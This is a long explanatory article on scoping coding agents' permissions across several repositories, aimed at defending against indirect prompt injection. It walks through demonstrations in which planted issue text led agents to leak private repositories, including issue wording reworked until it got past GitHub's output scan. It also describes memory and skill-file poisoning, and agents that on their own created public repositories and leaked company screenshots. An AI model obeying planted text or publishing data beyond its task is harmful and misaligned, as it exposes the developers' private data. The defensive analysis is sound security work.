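# Permission scoping for coding agents that work across several projects

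## Coding agents, projects and planted instructions

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the model's tool calls and can refuse them. Developers use these agents on projects, which are repositories or workspaces, each with its own files, contributors and level of confidentiality. A session is one run of an agent, with one context and one set of permissions. Permission scoping means deciding which files, commands, credentials and network addresses a session may use, and having something other than the model enforce that decision.

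Permission scoping is most needed when one session reaches several projects. Strangers can often write in one of a company's projects, for instance by opening an issue, but not in the others. If the agent treats their text as an instruction, it acts with the permissions of the developer who started the session. A planted instruction is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, so that the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection.

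### Three repositories and one request

Suppose a developer has three repositories. "parser" is public, and anyone can open an issue there. "billing" is private and depends on parser. "deploy" is also private and holds the production settings. The developer asks an agent to fix an open bug in parser and update billing to match.

Requests like this are ordinary. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 171 real tasks that need changes in two or more repositories at once. They ran each task's tests against every combination of patched and unpatched repositories, and kept the task only if the tests passed with all the patches and failed with any fewer. In one task, the login proxy oauth2-proxy and the web gateway Higress together mangled cookies when a session refreshed. Fixing this required both changing the proxy to keep the cookies as a list and changing the gateway to send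 each one separately. A strict limit of one repository per session would therefore get in the way of real work. But 165 of the 171 tasks involve exactly two repositories, as does the developer's request, which needs parser and billing but not deploy.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the developer's message. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds with a message for the developer and no further call.

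For the example request, the first call might fetch the open issue in parser, which adds the issue's text to the context. Later calls read the faulty source file, edit it, run parser's tests, and open the files in billing that use the changed function. Each query contains everything that came before, so a sentence from the issue that entered the context at step two is still there when the agent edits billing at step forty. Codex does replace a very long conversation with a shorter substitute, but its purpose is to save space, not to remove untrusted text.

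A coding agent's model only proposes actions, each as a tool name with arguments, and the harness carries them out. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) sort the effects of these actions into read, write and execute. In Pi, the open-source agent they worked with, one tool reads files, two change them and a fourth runs shell commands. Execute is by far the broadest kind, because an unrestricted command can read secrets, rewrite the project's history, install packages or reach the network. Permission to execute therefore includes permission to read and write, unless something outside the model confines the command.

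Even an execute permission limited to running tests can let an agent run any code in the project, because the Python test runner pytest imports the project's own modules. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put malicious code into 20 real repositories and ran Codex with the model GPT-5.4 on four kinds of task, for 1,920 runs in total. They counted an attack as successful when a secret they had placed in the environment reached a server they controlled. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the request was to run the tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. In the test-running case, an attack can succeed without the model misreading anything, because running the tests as the user asked also runs the malicious code.

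### Why the model cannot reliably tell a request from a file

The developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings are parts of the context that deserve trust. Bouras and colleagues count everything that comes from the repository or from command output as untrusted. The harness assembles the prompt, so it can record where each part came from, but the model receives one stream. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

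Programmers have solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Passing the text as a parameter prevents this, because the database engine never executes parameters. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no separate slot for data.

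Model developers mark each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally track roles by these tags. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect. Then they put the user's words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Across four models, the classifier still gave those words a 76–88% probability of being the user's, so the way the text sounded outweighed its tag.

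The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted text registered least as the user's to 70% when it registered most. The probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

Those commercial models have become harder to attack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the same document, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But these rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system with a graphical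 interface and no safeguards, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

An attacker who can open issues at will can easily repeat an attack. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of working, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works is about 63%.

When Zhu and colleagues added explicit security rules to the agent's instructions, the agent warned the user more often, but successful attacks did not fall significantly. The warnings often came after the malicious code had run.

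### Where planted text can sit

Any text the harness puts into the context can carry a planted instruction. In the example, these are the likely places in and around parser:

| Place | How it reaches the model | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | The agent fetches it from the issue tracker | Anyone with an account |
| README | The agent opens it to learn about the project | Anyone whose change a maintainer accepts |
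| Agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | The harness loads it automatically | The same contributors |
| Skill file, a reusable prompt for one kind of task | The harness offers or loads it | The same contributors |
| Source comment | The agent reads the file around it | The same contributors, and authors of bundled code |
| Tool output, such as a test log | The harness appends it after a command | Authors of the tests, of dependencies, or of a page the command fetches |

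An issue is the easiest place for an outsider to plant instructions, because no maintainer has to approve it first. An instruction file is harder for an outsider to change, but instructions planted there have more influence on the agent. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex checks the directories for such files and treats their contents as instructions. The harness presents the file to the model as a command, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking data for one.

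Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used coding agents and found at least one usable entry point in every one. All eight kept rule files inside the workspace, where an attacker with access to it could change them, and seven loaded those files without notifying the user. The researchers also got planted text in through directory listings, where the name of a file is enough, and through the descriptions that MCP servers give of their tools. (An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol.)

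Planted instructions also appear on web pages. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* (2026) summarizes a December 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found 531 domains serving the same file. The file is disguised as a backup skill and contains instructions for coding agents to copy a project's entire committed history to an outside server. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent complied.

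### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A planted instruction can do damage only through the permissions the agent already has. In most setups the agent has ambient authority, which means it can act on anything it can name, without a separate grant. An agent running under the developer's account, for example, can change a settings file in deploy if it knows the file's path.

The classic account of how this goes wrong is Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in its home directory, so the administrators had given it a license to write there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. A user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler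 had a license for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in that directory, since some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It also could not just check for the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy attributed the problem to the fact that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and could not specify which one a given write should use. Hardy proposed that each request carry its own specific grant of authority, called a capability.

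A coding agent is a worse deputy than Tymshare's compiler because the compiler's user could supply only a file name, while someone who writes an issue can propose the whole action. David C argues in a post that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused one can do. The post also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

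Taken literally, that rule is too strict for the example. The stranger who reported the bug cannot push code to parser, so an agent that had read the report could not fix the bug either. Least privilege, an older principle that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is more workable. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). The main reason given in that passage is to limit the damage from accident or error, so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker. For the developer's request, it would allow the agent to read and edit code in parser and billing and run their tests, but would give it no access to deploy.

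### Three conditions for a leak

Least privilege removes deploy from the session but leaves parser and billing together, because the task needs both. Whether that pair is dangerous depends on what else the session can do. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An outgoing channel, meaning any way for data to leave a session, can be as simple as a request to load an image.

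The example meets all three conditions through normal work. The code in billing is private, a stranger wrote the issue, and a bug fix in a public project usually ends with a public comment or pull request. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a single tool can also combine all three. In the demonstration he discusses, an issue in a public repository led an agent to publish details of private ones.

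Willison's test covers data theft. An attacker who wants to change something doesn't need an outgoing channel, only an agent that reads the attacker's text and has permission to write to the target. Bouras and colleagues describe a case in which a planted message in a test's output leads an agent to replace a signing key in the source code with one the attacker controls, which lets the attacker forge login tokens. If the example session could write to deploy, instructions in a stranger's issue could lead the agent to change production settings, and a filter on outgoing traffic would not stop it.

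### From one project to three

If a session can reach only the parser project, an instruction planted in an issue can still do harm, for example by getting the agent to write a bad patch. But the code is already public, and the patch lands in the same project as the planted instruction, where parser's maintainers will review it.

Each added project creates more routes by which text written in one project can cause an action in another. If each direction counts separately, two projects have two routes, three have six, and *n* have *n*(*n* − 1). The routes that start in parser are the most dangerous because anyone can write there, and they lead to billing's private code and to the production settings. Fewer people can use the route from billing to deploy, but it would still let a contractor who works only on billing influence production.

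So a person who can write text in one project can now reach other projects through the agent. The access lists on the three repositories have not changed, and the hosting service would still block the stranger from writing to the deploy repository directly. But it would let the agent write there, because the agent uses the developer's credentials and the developer is on the access list.

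## How an instruction planted in one project acts on another

Researchers have published two detailed demonstrations in which a stranger's issue in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of a private one. In the first, from May 2025, a user was chatting with the agent. In the second, from July 2026, the agent ran automatically with no one watching. Both teams attacked their own repositories.

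### The Invariant Labs case

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, built the demonstration that Willison discusses in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They connected Claude Desktop, a chat application that can use MCP servers, to a test account through GitHub's own MCP server. The account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects. They planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository, then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

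| Step | Permission that allowed it | Did the request need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue on the game | GitHub lets anyone with an account do this | Not applicable |
| The agent reads the issue | Read access to the public repository | Yes |
| The agent fetches data from private repositories | Read access to everything in the user's account | No |
| The agent opens a public pull request containing that data | Write access to the public repository | No |
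| No one stops the calls | A standing approval for the agent's tools | No |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then very recent. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

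The agent needed read access to the private repositories to have anything to leak, and write access to the public one to open the pull request. The tools worked as intended, and nobody had tampered with the MCP server. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend a rule that limits each session to one repository, which would have blocked the third step.

### GitLost

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone assigning an issue. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, runs an agent in such a job, following instructions that a maintainer writes in a Markdown file.

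Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Security got one of these workflows to leak a private file. The attack began with a public-repository issue that looked like an ordinary work request. As in the Invariant case, opening the issue required no permission from the repository's owner.

Next, a person or an automation had to assign the issue, because assignment triggered this workflow. Levi attributes this step to an automation, while mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned the issue themselves. The difference matters because, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows run by default only for users with write access or higher, so a stranger would normally need a maintainer, or a bot that assigns new issues. But checking who starts a run does not make the issue's text more trustworthy.

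The agent then used its read access to the public repository to read the issue, and fetched the README files of both that repository and a private one. According to mcp.directory, which examined the published copy of the workflow file, the file declared read access only to its own repository, so the access to the private one came from a separate read-only token that the researchers had configured.

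Finally, the agent's reply appeared as a public comment containing the private file's contents. The workflow was only allowed to write a comment, and the agent could not post it directly. The agent proposed the text and a separate job posted it, an arrangement GitHub calls safe outputs. The rules for that job covered the kind of action but did not cover whether the text contained private data.

GitHub had safeguards against such leaks, including a scan of proposed output. Levi varied the wording of the issue until one version got past them. The private README held only a title and a short line, but the token would have let the agent read longer and more sensitive files in the same way.

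Accounts of GitHub's response conflict. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July 2026 that Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added one or answered a request for comment. *GitLost* (Callahan, 2026) and Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* both report that GitHub later updated its documentation. Callahan adds that the company issued no security advisory. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the product to all its users on October 28.

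### Five routes between projects

Both demonstrations combined a shared context with a shared credential. Either one alone can connect two projects, and so can three other routes that need neither.

When an agent reads two projects in one session, they share a context, so text from the first can influence what the agent does with the second. In the developer's request, for example, text in the parser issue could influence how the agent handles billing's code.

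An attacker needs little control over a project to plant instructions in it, as a flaw called CamoLeak shows. Gülen (2025) describes how the researcher Omer Mayraz put instructions in a pull request description, inside a comment that the normal web page does not display. GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub, read the comment along with the rest of the repository's content and could then leak private source code through image requests. GitHub fixed the flaw by disabling images in the chat, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). This blocked the leak through images but did not stop the assistant from reading planted text.

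Suppose the developer runs separate sessions for parser and billing but gives both the same GitHub token. An instruction in a parser issue can still lead the parser session to request billing's files from GitHub by name, even though the two sessions have separate contexts. This setup is easy to create by accident. Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes the straightforward way to connect an agent, which is to put a token in the environment and tell the agent that it can use GitHub's command-line program.

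Attackers also use shared credentials without involving a model. Sophos's account of a breach of GitHub's internal repositories lists the reuse of stolen tokens to move between repositories, build systems and organizations. A planted instruction makes the theft unnecessary, because the agent already holds the token and can use it for the attacker.

The developer probably keeps all three repositories in neighboring folders on one machine, so an agent working on `parser` can open files in `deploy` even without a GitHub token. GitHub's access lists don't apply to copies already on the disk.

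Automated jobs have a similar problem. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job runs in the same trust domain by default, so a rogue agent could interfere with MCP servers or read authentication secrets. Zhu and colleagues showed that such access is enough for a leak. In their experiment, code from a repository sent a secret from the agent's environment to an outside server. The experiment did not involve a second project, but the same environment could hold a credential for one.

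Many agents load some instructions from shared settings or memory in every project, such as a developer's personal preferences, notes from earlier sessions, or a team's skill files. If an agent working on the parser project can edit any of these, an instruction planted in a parser issue can end up in the context of a later session on the deploy project, even if the two projects are never open at the same time.

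The closest documented case had no attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organizations. Developers had asked agents for before-and-after screenshots of their changes. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a pull request, so agents created new public repositories to hold them (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. The security company Glow, which discovered the leak, found that 93% of cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, where a check of the company's own GitHub organization would miss them.

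One agent's workaround became standard procedure for others through shared skill files, according to Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026). That article is labeled as AI-generated, and its figures come from Glow alone, so it is uncertain how far the workaround spread. But the same mechanism would spread an attacker's planted instruction equally well.

Developers often copy source files, templates and agent instruction files from one repository to another. If billing includes a copy of parser's code, any instruction in that code's comments is copied too. An agent with access only to billing will then read text that a parser contributor wrote. Separating the two projects' sessions does not prevent this, because the instruction does not pass through a shared credential, folder or setting.

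An instruction could also spread by itself if it led the agent to copy it into other files. Any agent that read a copy and could write to another repository could then spread it further. Ordinary malicious code already spreads like this. Sophos describes CanisterWorm, malware that copies itself through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and through developers' workflows. The worm runs as code, so it does not depend on misleading a model.

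### Three harms

The first harm is a leak of a second project's data. For this, the agent needs read access to that project and an outgoing channel that the attacker can see, and it had both in each demonstration. An attacker can get billing's source code this way without the agent changing anything in billing.

An agent needs write access to the second project to change its code. The GitLost agent's token was read-only, so it could not have done this. Other workflows have write access because their owners set them up to carry changes between repositories. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an owner can let a workflow create issues and pull requests in other repositories, and use a wildcard so that the agent names the target during the run. If the developer set up such a workflow to keep billing in sync with parser, an instruction in a parser issue could influence both what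 the agent proposes and in which repository.

The damage a planted instruction does in another project depends largely on whether someone reviews the change. A bad pull request in the billing project still has to get past a reviewer, while a direct write to the deploy project's production settings could take effect immediately.

The third harm comes from text left behind for a later session. The agent only needs write access to a file that a later session will load, such as a settings file, a saved note or a skill file. If a session can write to the developer's shared notes, it can affect a session next week that has deploy access, credentials and a network connection, even if the first session has none of these. Such text could also go in the rule files that Lee and colleagues found inside the workspaces of all eight agents they examined.

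This third harm is the hardest to trace. In a leak or a direct change, the planted text and the harmful action appear in the record of the same session. But when the text has passed through a settings file, the log of the session where the damage occurred shows only that the agent followed its standing instructions. An investigator would have to find the earlier session in which those instructions were written.

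### Demonstrations and real attacks

The Invariant case, GitLost and CamoLeak are researchers' demonstrations. Cross reported in September 2026 that no use of GitLost against real victims had been confirmed (*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*). The screenshot leak exposed real companies' data, but no attacker was involved.

However, Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose automated workflows used AI agents from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker hid the instruction in a part of an issue that a model reads but people do not see on the page.

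Attackers can also post to many repositories quickly. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most posted within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026. These contained hidden shell commands meant for ordinary automation. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether any code had changed. None of the posts contained instructions for a language model, but an attacker could plant those in the same way and just as quickly.

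Although there is strong evidence that the attack works, few signs exist that anyone has used it to get from one company project to another. This may be partly because such attacks are hard to notice, since the agent's requests look the same to GitHub as the developer's own.

### Misconfiguration or design fault

Several developers who read Noma's report blamed the researchers' configuration. In comments quoted by mcp.directory, one pointed out that Noma had created a token with access to private repositories and chosen to give it to an agent. Another cited GitHub's documentation, which advises owners to limit access to the minimum set of repositories. A year earlier, a Hacker News commenter had made the same objection to the Invariant case, arguing that the attack would have failed with one of the single-repository tokens GitHub offers.

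This objection is correct about both demonstrations. Neither task required access to private repositories, and an agent without that access could not have leaked their contents. According to *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's GitHub tools in a default installation of Agentic Workflows can read only the current repository and public ones. The owner has to add a token or an app before the tools can read other private repositories.

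Adding a token can give a workflow access to more repositories than the developer intended. A separate setting limits which repositories the tools can reach, but if the owner leaves it out, it defaults to "all", meaning everything the token covers. Suppose the developer adds an existing token so that a parser workflow can read billing. If the token also covers deploy, the workflow can now read the production settings too.

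The researchers see this as a design problem. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner argue that the server's code has no flaw that GitHub could patch, and that the fix must come from the system around the agent. Their report recommends their own company's product for this, so they had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But David C, writing for a government agency with nothing to sell, also concludes that designers should assume a model can be confused. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi attributes the danger to giving an agent access to private repositories while it takes input from a public one.

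GitHub's documents are consistent with both views. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take over a component and make it do anything its privileges allow. By that standard, the GitLost agent acted within the design, since the owner had granted both the token and the right to comment. The design limits the damage only as far as the owner limits those permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the released version's read-only defaults and separate write jobs do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so its protection also depends on how each owner configures a workflow.

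GitHub also offers integrity filtering, which hides content below a chosen level of trust from the agent (GitHub Next, *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*). However, if an agent's job is to answer strangers' issues, a filter that removes strangers' text would also hide the issues it is supposed to answer.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggests giving an agent only permissions that the person it is dealing with also has. This is close to the rule of thumb that was too strict for the developer's bug fix, but it suits the GitLost workflow well, because an agent replying to strangers on a public issue needs access only to what those strangers can read.

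The bug fix is a better test of the two claims because the agent needs access to a private project. Suppose the developer creates a token for parser and billing only. The agent can no longer reach deploy, so careful configuration has removed the worst outcome. But Willison's three conditions for a leak still hold, and a planted instruction could expose billing's code even though the task requires every permission the agent has.

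Misconfiguration therefore explains why the agents in the two demonstrations could reach private data they had no use for, but not why a stranger's text could direct them once they had access. A narrower token does not stop such text from directing an agent. The developer can solve the problem for deploy by leaving it out of the token's scope, but has to decide whether parser and billing should share a session at all.

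## Grouping projects and giving each group its own namespace

Before narrowing a token's permissions or splitting a session, the developer has to decide which projects can be grouped together. The first step is to list, for each project, who can add text to it, how confidential it is, and what an agent working there can change.

| Project | Who can put text in it | How confidential it is | What an agent there can change |
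|---|---|---|---|
| parser | Anyone with an account, through issues and comments; contributors, through changes a maintainer accepts | Public | Public code and comments, and indirectly billing, which depends on parser |
| billing | Employees and contractors with access; parser's contributors, through copied code | Private source code | Private code, once a reviewer approves |
| deploy | The few people who run production | Private production settings | Production settings, possibly with immediate effect |

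The column on who can put text in a project is the easiest to get wrong, because text also comes from sources that the project's access list doesn't cover, such as copied code and the output of outside packages.

A group is as open to strangers as its most open project and as sensitive as its most sensitive one. If parser and deploy share a group, text written by strangers can reach the production settings. It is therefore best to group projects whose rows in the table are similar. The three repositories have different rows, so each belongs in its own group, and the request to change parser and billing together is an exception that the developer should make deliberately.

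### Counting the routes

An agent that can reach *n* projects in one session has *n*(*n* − 1) routes from one project to another. For a company with twelve projects, that is 12 × 11 = 132 routes. Splitting the projects into four groups of three and limiting each session to one group reduces the total to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Limiting each session to one project leaves no routes within a session, although shared tokens, folders or notes can still connect the projects.

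Large groups account for most of the routes. Dividing twelve projects into one group of nine and three single projects also makes four groups, but leaves 72 routes. Developers can easily have more than twelve projects. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which presents a memory system for coding agents, includes a six-month self-study covering 27 projects on two machines. One session with access to all 27 would have 702 routes, while nine groups of three would have 54.

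The total includes every route, dangerous or not. Suppose three of the twelve projects are public. In a single session, 3 × 9 = 27 routes lead from a public project to a private one. If the developer makes four groups of three and puts each public project in a different group, six such routes remain. If the three public projects share a group, none remain, although the total is 24 either way.

### One repository per session

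After their Pac-Man demonstration, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend a short policy that a program outside the model applies to tool calls. If two calls in one session use actions on the policy's list of repository actions but differ in the repository's name or owner, the program blocks the second. The program must check the owner too, because anyone can create a repository called "parser" under their own account.

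In the demonstration, the agent first read issues in the public repository, so the program would have refused its first request for a private repository. This safeguard works even when the planted instruction has completely misled the model.

The rule has two gaps. It can't check a shell command that opens a neighboring folder, because the command has no repository argument to compare. Also, the first call sets the repository for the session, so text the agent reads before that call, such as a web page, can influence which repository is chosen.

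A harness can close the second gap by setting the agent's repository before the agent starts. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can change only the repository the user specified for the task. By default, it can also read context only from that repository, but an owner can configure broader read access. With that access, an agent assigned to parser could leak billing's code in a public pull request.

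Either limit would stop a single session from both fixing parser and updating billing, or from completing any of the tasks that Chen and colleagues collected. An ordinary token for parser and billing would allow the bug fix, but the example policy from Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, who object that ordinary tokens are too rigid, would not. A more flexible version would refuse a call only when its repository belongs to a different group from the first repository.

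### Letting earlier reading decide

An older policy allows more combinations by taking into account what someone has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned a rule for financial analysts into a model of computer access. Under that rule, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans may not advise a rival oil company, but may still advise a bank.

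The model puts each company's files in one dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. The computer records which files each person has opened. It grants a request if the file is in a dataset the person has already opened, or in a conflict class where the person has opened nothing. An analyst may open any company's files first, but after opening Oil Company A's files, they can no longer open Oil Company B's.

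Suppose the developer puts parser and deploy in one conflict class and billing in another. A session could then open parser and billing, or billing and deploy, but never parser and deploy together. This lets the agent read what it needs to fix the bug while keeping text written by strangers away from the production settings, at least within one session.

Text can still get from parser to deploy in two steps, if one session reads parser and writes to billing and a later session reads billing and changes deploy. Brewer and Nash describe the same problem with two analysts who share access to a bank's files. They solve it with a second rule, which lets a person write to a dataset only if that person cannot read sensitive data from any other. Here, that rule would again forbid the bug fix, because the session reads parser and writes to billing.

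Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, criticizes this restriction because it lets each subject write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposes letting conflicts change as information moves. In the example, once a session that has read parser writes to billing, billing would take on parser's conflict with deploy, and no later session could open both billing and deploy. More and more projects would come into conflict with deploy unless the developer had a way to lift these conflicts, such as having a reviewer read the change.

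The model has to be adjusted for coding agents because it protects secrets and lets data that is safe to share flow anywhere. Applied literally, it would let parser's code reach deploy, since that code is public. The developer has to restrict parser because of who writes to it.

The other adjustment is to who counts as a person. Brewer and Nash apply their rules to people rather than to each program a person runs, because someone who opens rival datasets in two programs still knows both. By contrast, Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with an empty context, so each session could count as a new person. But the agent also writes notes for itself and loads them in later sessions. If sessions on parser and deploy share those notes, what the agent reads in one can carry over to the other, so separate sessions need separate memory too.

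### What each group needs for itself

A namespace is a limited set of names an agent can use to refer to things. If billing's files have no name in parser's namespace, an instruction planted in parser cannot get the agent to open them. This holds only if a program outside the model looks up every name and rejects any that aren't in the namespace. Leaving a path out of the prompt is not enough, since an agent can guess that `../deploy` exists. On a developer's machine, operating-system namespaces can enforce the restriction.

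Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare an agent's context to the memory of a running program, which an operating system keeps separate from other programs' memory. They tested four general-purpose agents, including the widely used OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data in one shared context and checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because they consider them more tightly controlled, so the results show which faults to look for in a coding agent but not how common those faults are.

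Six kinds of names need a separate version for each group:

| Kind of name | Version for one group | What can happen if groups share it |
|---|---|---|
| File path | One root folder, with no path that leads out of it | A session on parser opens deploy's settings |
| Tool name | "Add comment" works only on the group's repositories | The agent chooses any repository the account can reach |
| Memory | The group's own notes | A note saved during work on parser influences work on deploy |
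| Cache | Keys that include the group's name | A build uses files that another project's run saved |
| Credential | "github" means a token for this group only | A session on parser fetches billing's code |
| Log | A folder that other groups' sessions cannot read | Private code or planted text in an old log enters a new context |

Logs need one exception to the separation between groups, because an investigator tracing a planted note has to read across them. A person or a separate logging program can have that access without any agent having it. Each log entry should record the repository's full name and the session, so the investigator can tell where a note came from.

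### Who resolves a name

The mapping from a project name, such as "billing", to a folder determines what the agent's actions affect. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) shows why the agent must not control this mapping. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can write anywhere in its workspace, and a separate server that holds a GitHub token searches the workspace for repositories. If the server identified each folder by the repository named in its git settings, the agent could create a folder whose settings name another repository, and the server would treat it as that repository.

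GitHub therefore has the server first check the workflow's generated list of repositories. The server searches the workspace only for repositories missing from that list, and it checks the target against the owner's allowlist before using what it finds. GitHub acknowledges that a false name can still redirect a permitted action to a folder whose contents the agent chose.

The lookup can also enforce the grouping. GitHub's *Checkout Behavior Specification* (2026) covers workflows that receive a list of repositories when they run. By default, the program accepts up to ten and refuses a longer list entirely. It also refuses private repositories unless the owner opts in, and always refuses them if the workflow's own repository is public. A workflow in billing could therefore fetch parser, but one in parser could not fetch billing. This protection does not cover repositories that an owner writes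 directly into the workflow file.

Two projects can also use the same name. GitHub's program puts each repository from such a list in a folder named after both its owner and the repository, so two repositories named parser with different owners get separate folders. It won't use a folder that already exists. If GitHub redirects an old repository name to a new one, the program also checks the new name against the allowlist.

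Shortened names cause collisions. In *Context referencing some folders with the same name is bugged*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a workspace where two projects each had a folder called "front". When the user selected both folders, the editor showed the same path for each.

The same can happen to an agent's stored notes. *path_codec.rs*, a file from a third-party tool, reproduces the way Claude Code turns a project's path into a folder name. The conversion replaces every character except unaccented letters, digits and hyphens with a hyphen. The paths `/work/billing-api` and `/work/billing/api` both become `-work-billing-api`, so the two projects would share a folder unless Claude Code distinguishes them in some other way. A harness can avoid this by adding a hash of the full path to the folder name, and by refusing to start if another project already uses that name.

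### Dividing memory

Coding agents typically keep memory files at two levels, user and project. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), agents always load the user-level files but load a project's files only when started in that project. Some agents can move to another folder during a session without their project setting changing. An agent started in the parser project could then edit the billing project with parser's notes still in its context.

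GitHub Copilot also has two levels of memory. According to GitHub, Copilot uses stored facts about a repository only for work on that repository, but applies a user's preferences in every repository that user works in. It saves a repository fact only in response to someone with write access, and checks the fact against the current code before using it. It can't check preferences against code, so it uses its own judgment about whether they still apply. If an instruction planted in parser led Copilot to save a false preference, that preference could influence the same developer's work on deploy. In May 2026, GitHub changed the permission prompt for saving a memory to show which level the memory will have (GitHub, 2026).

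Claude Code keeps one folder of notes for each git repository. A setting lets several projects share one folder, which could serve as a group's memory. Instruction files are harder to keep apart, because Claude Code loads those in every folder above the one where it starts. If the three repositories sit side by side in one folder, an instruction file in that folder applies to all of them. If each group has its own parent folder, an instruction file there applies only to that group. Personal rules in the developer's home folder still apply to every project, so agents should not be able to edit them.

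Agents can also mix up projects without an attacker. In *Shared Memory Issue Across Different Projects*, a Cursor user reports finding notes from one project in another. *Bug Report*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes an agent that started in one project's folder and then read and changed files in another's. These are individual users' reports, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

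### Dividing caches

A build cache stores files from one run so that later runs don't have to recreate them. Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) announced that one such service now lets a repository read only the entries it saved itself. Previously, any repository in an organization could read entries saved by the others, so two projects that used the same key could get each other's files, and a public repository could read from a private one.

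GitHub Agentic Workflows has a feature called cache memory, a folder of files that an agent can read and change in successive runs. GitHub's specification explains that all runs once shared a flat folder, so an agent that had read strangers' text could leave a file for a more trusted run to load. GitHub now divides the folder by trust level, as GitHub's *Cache Memory* sets out:

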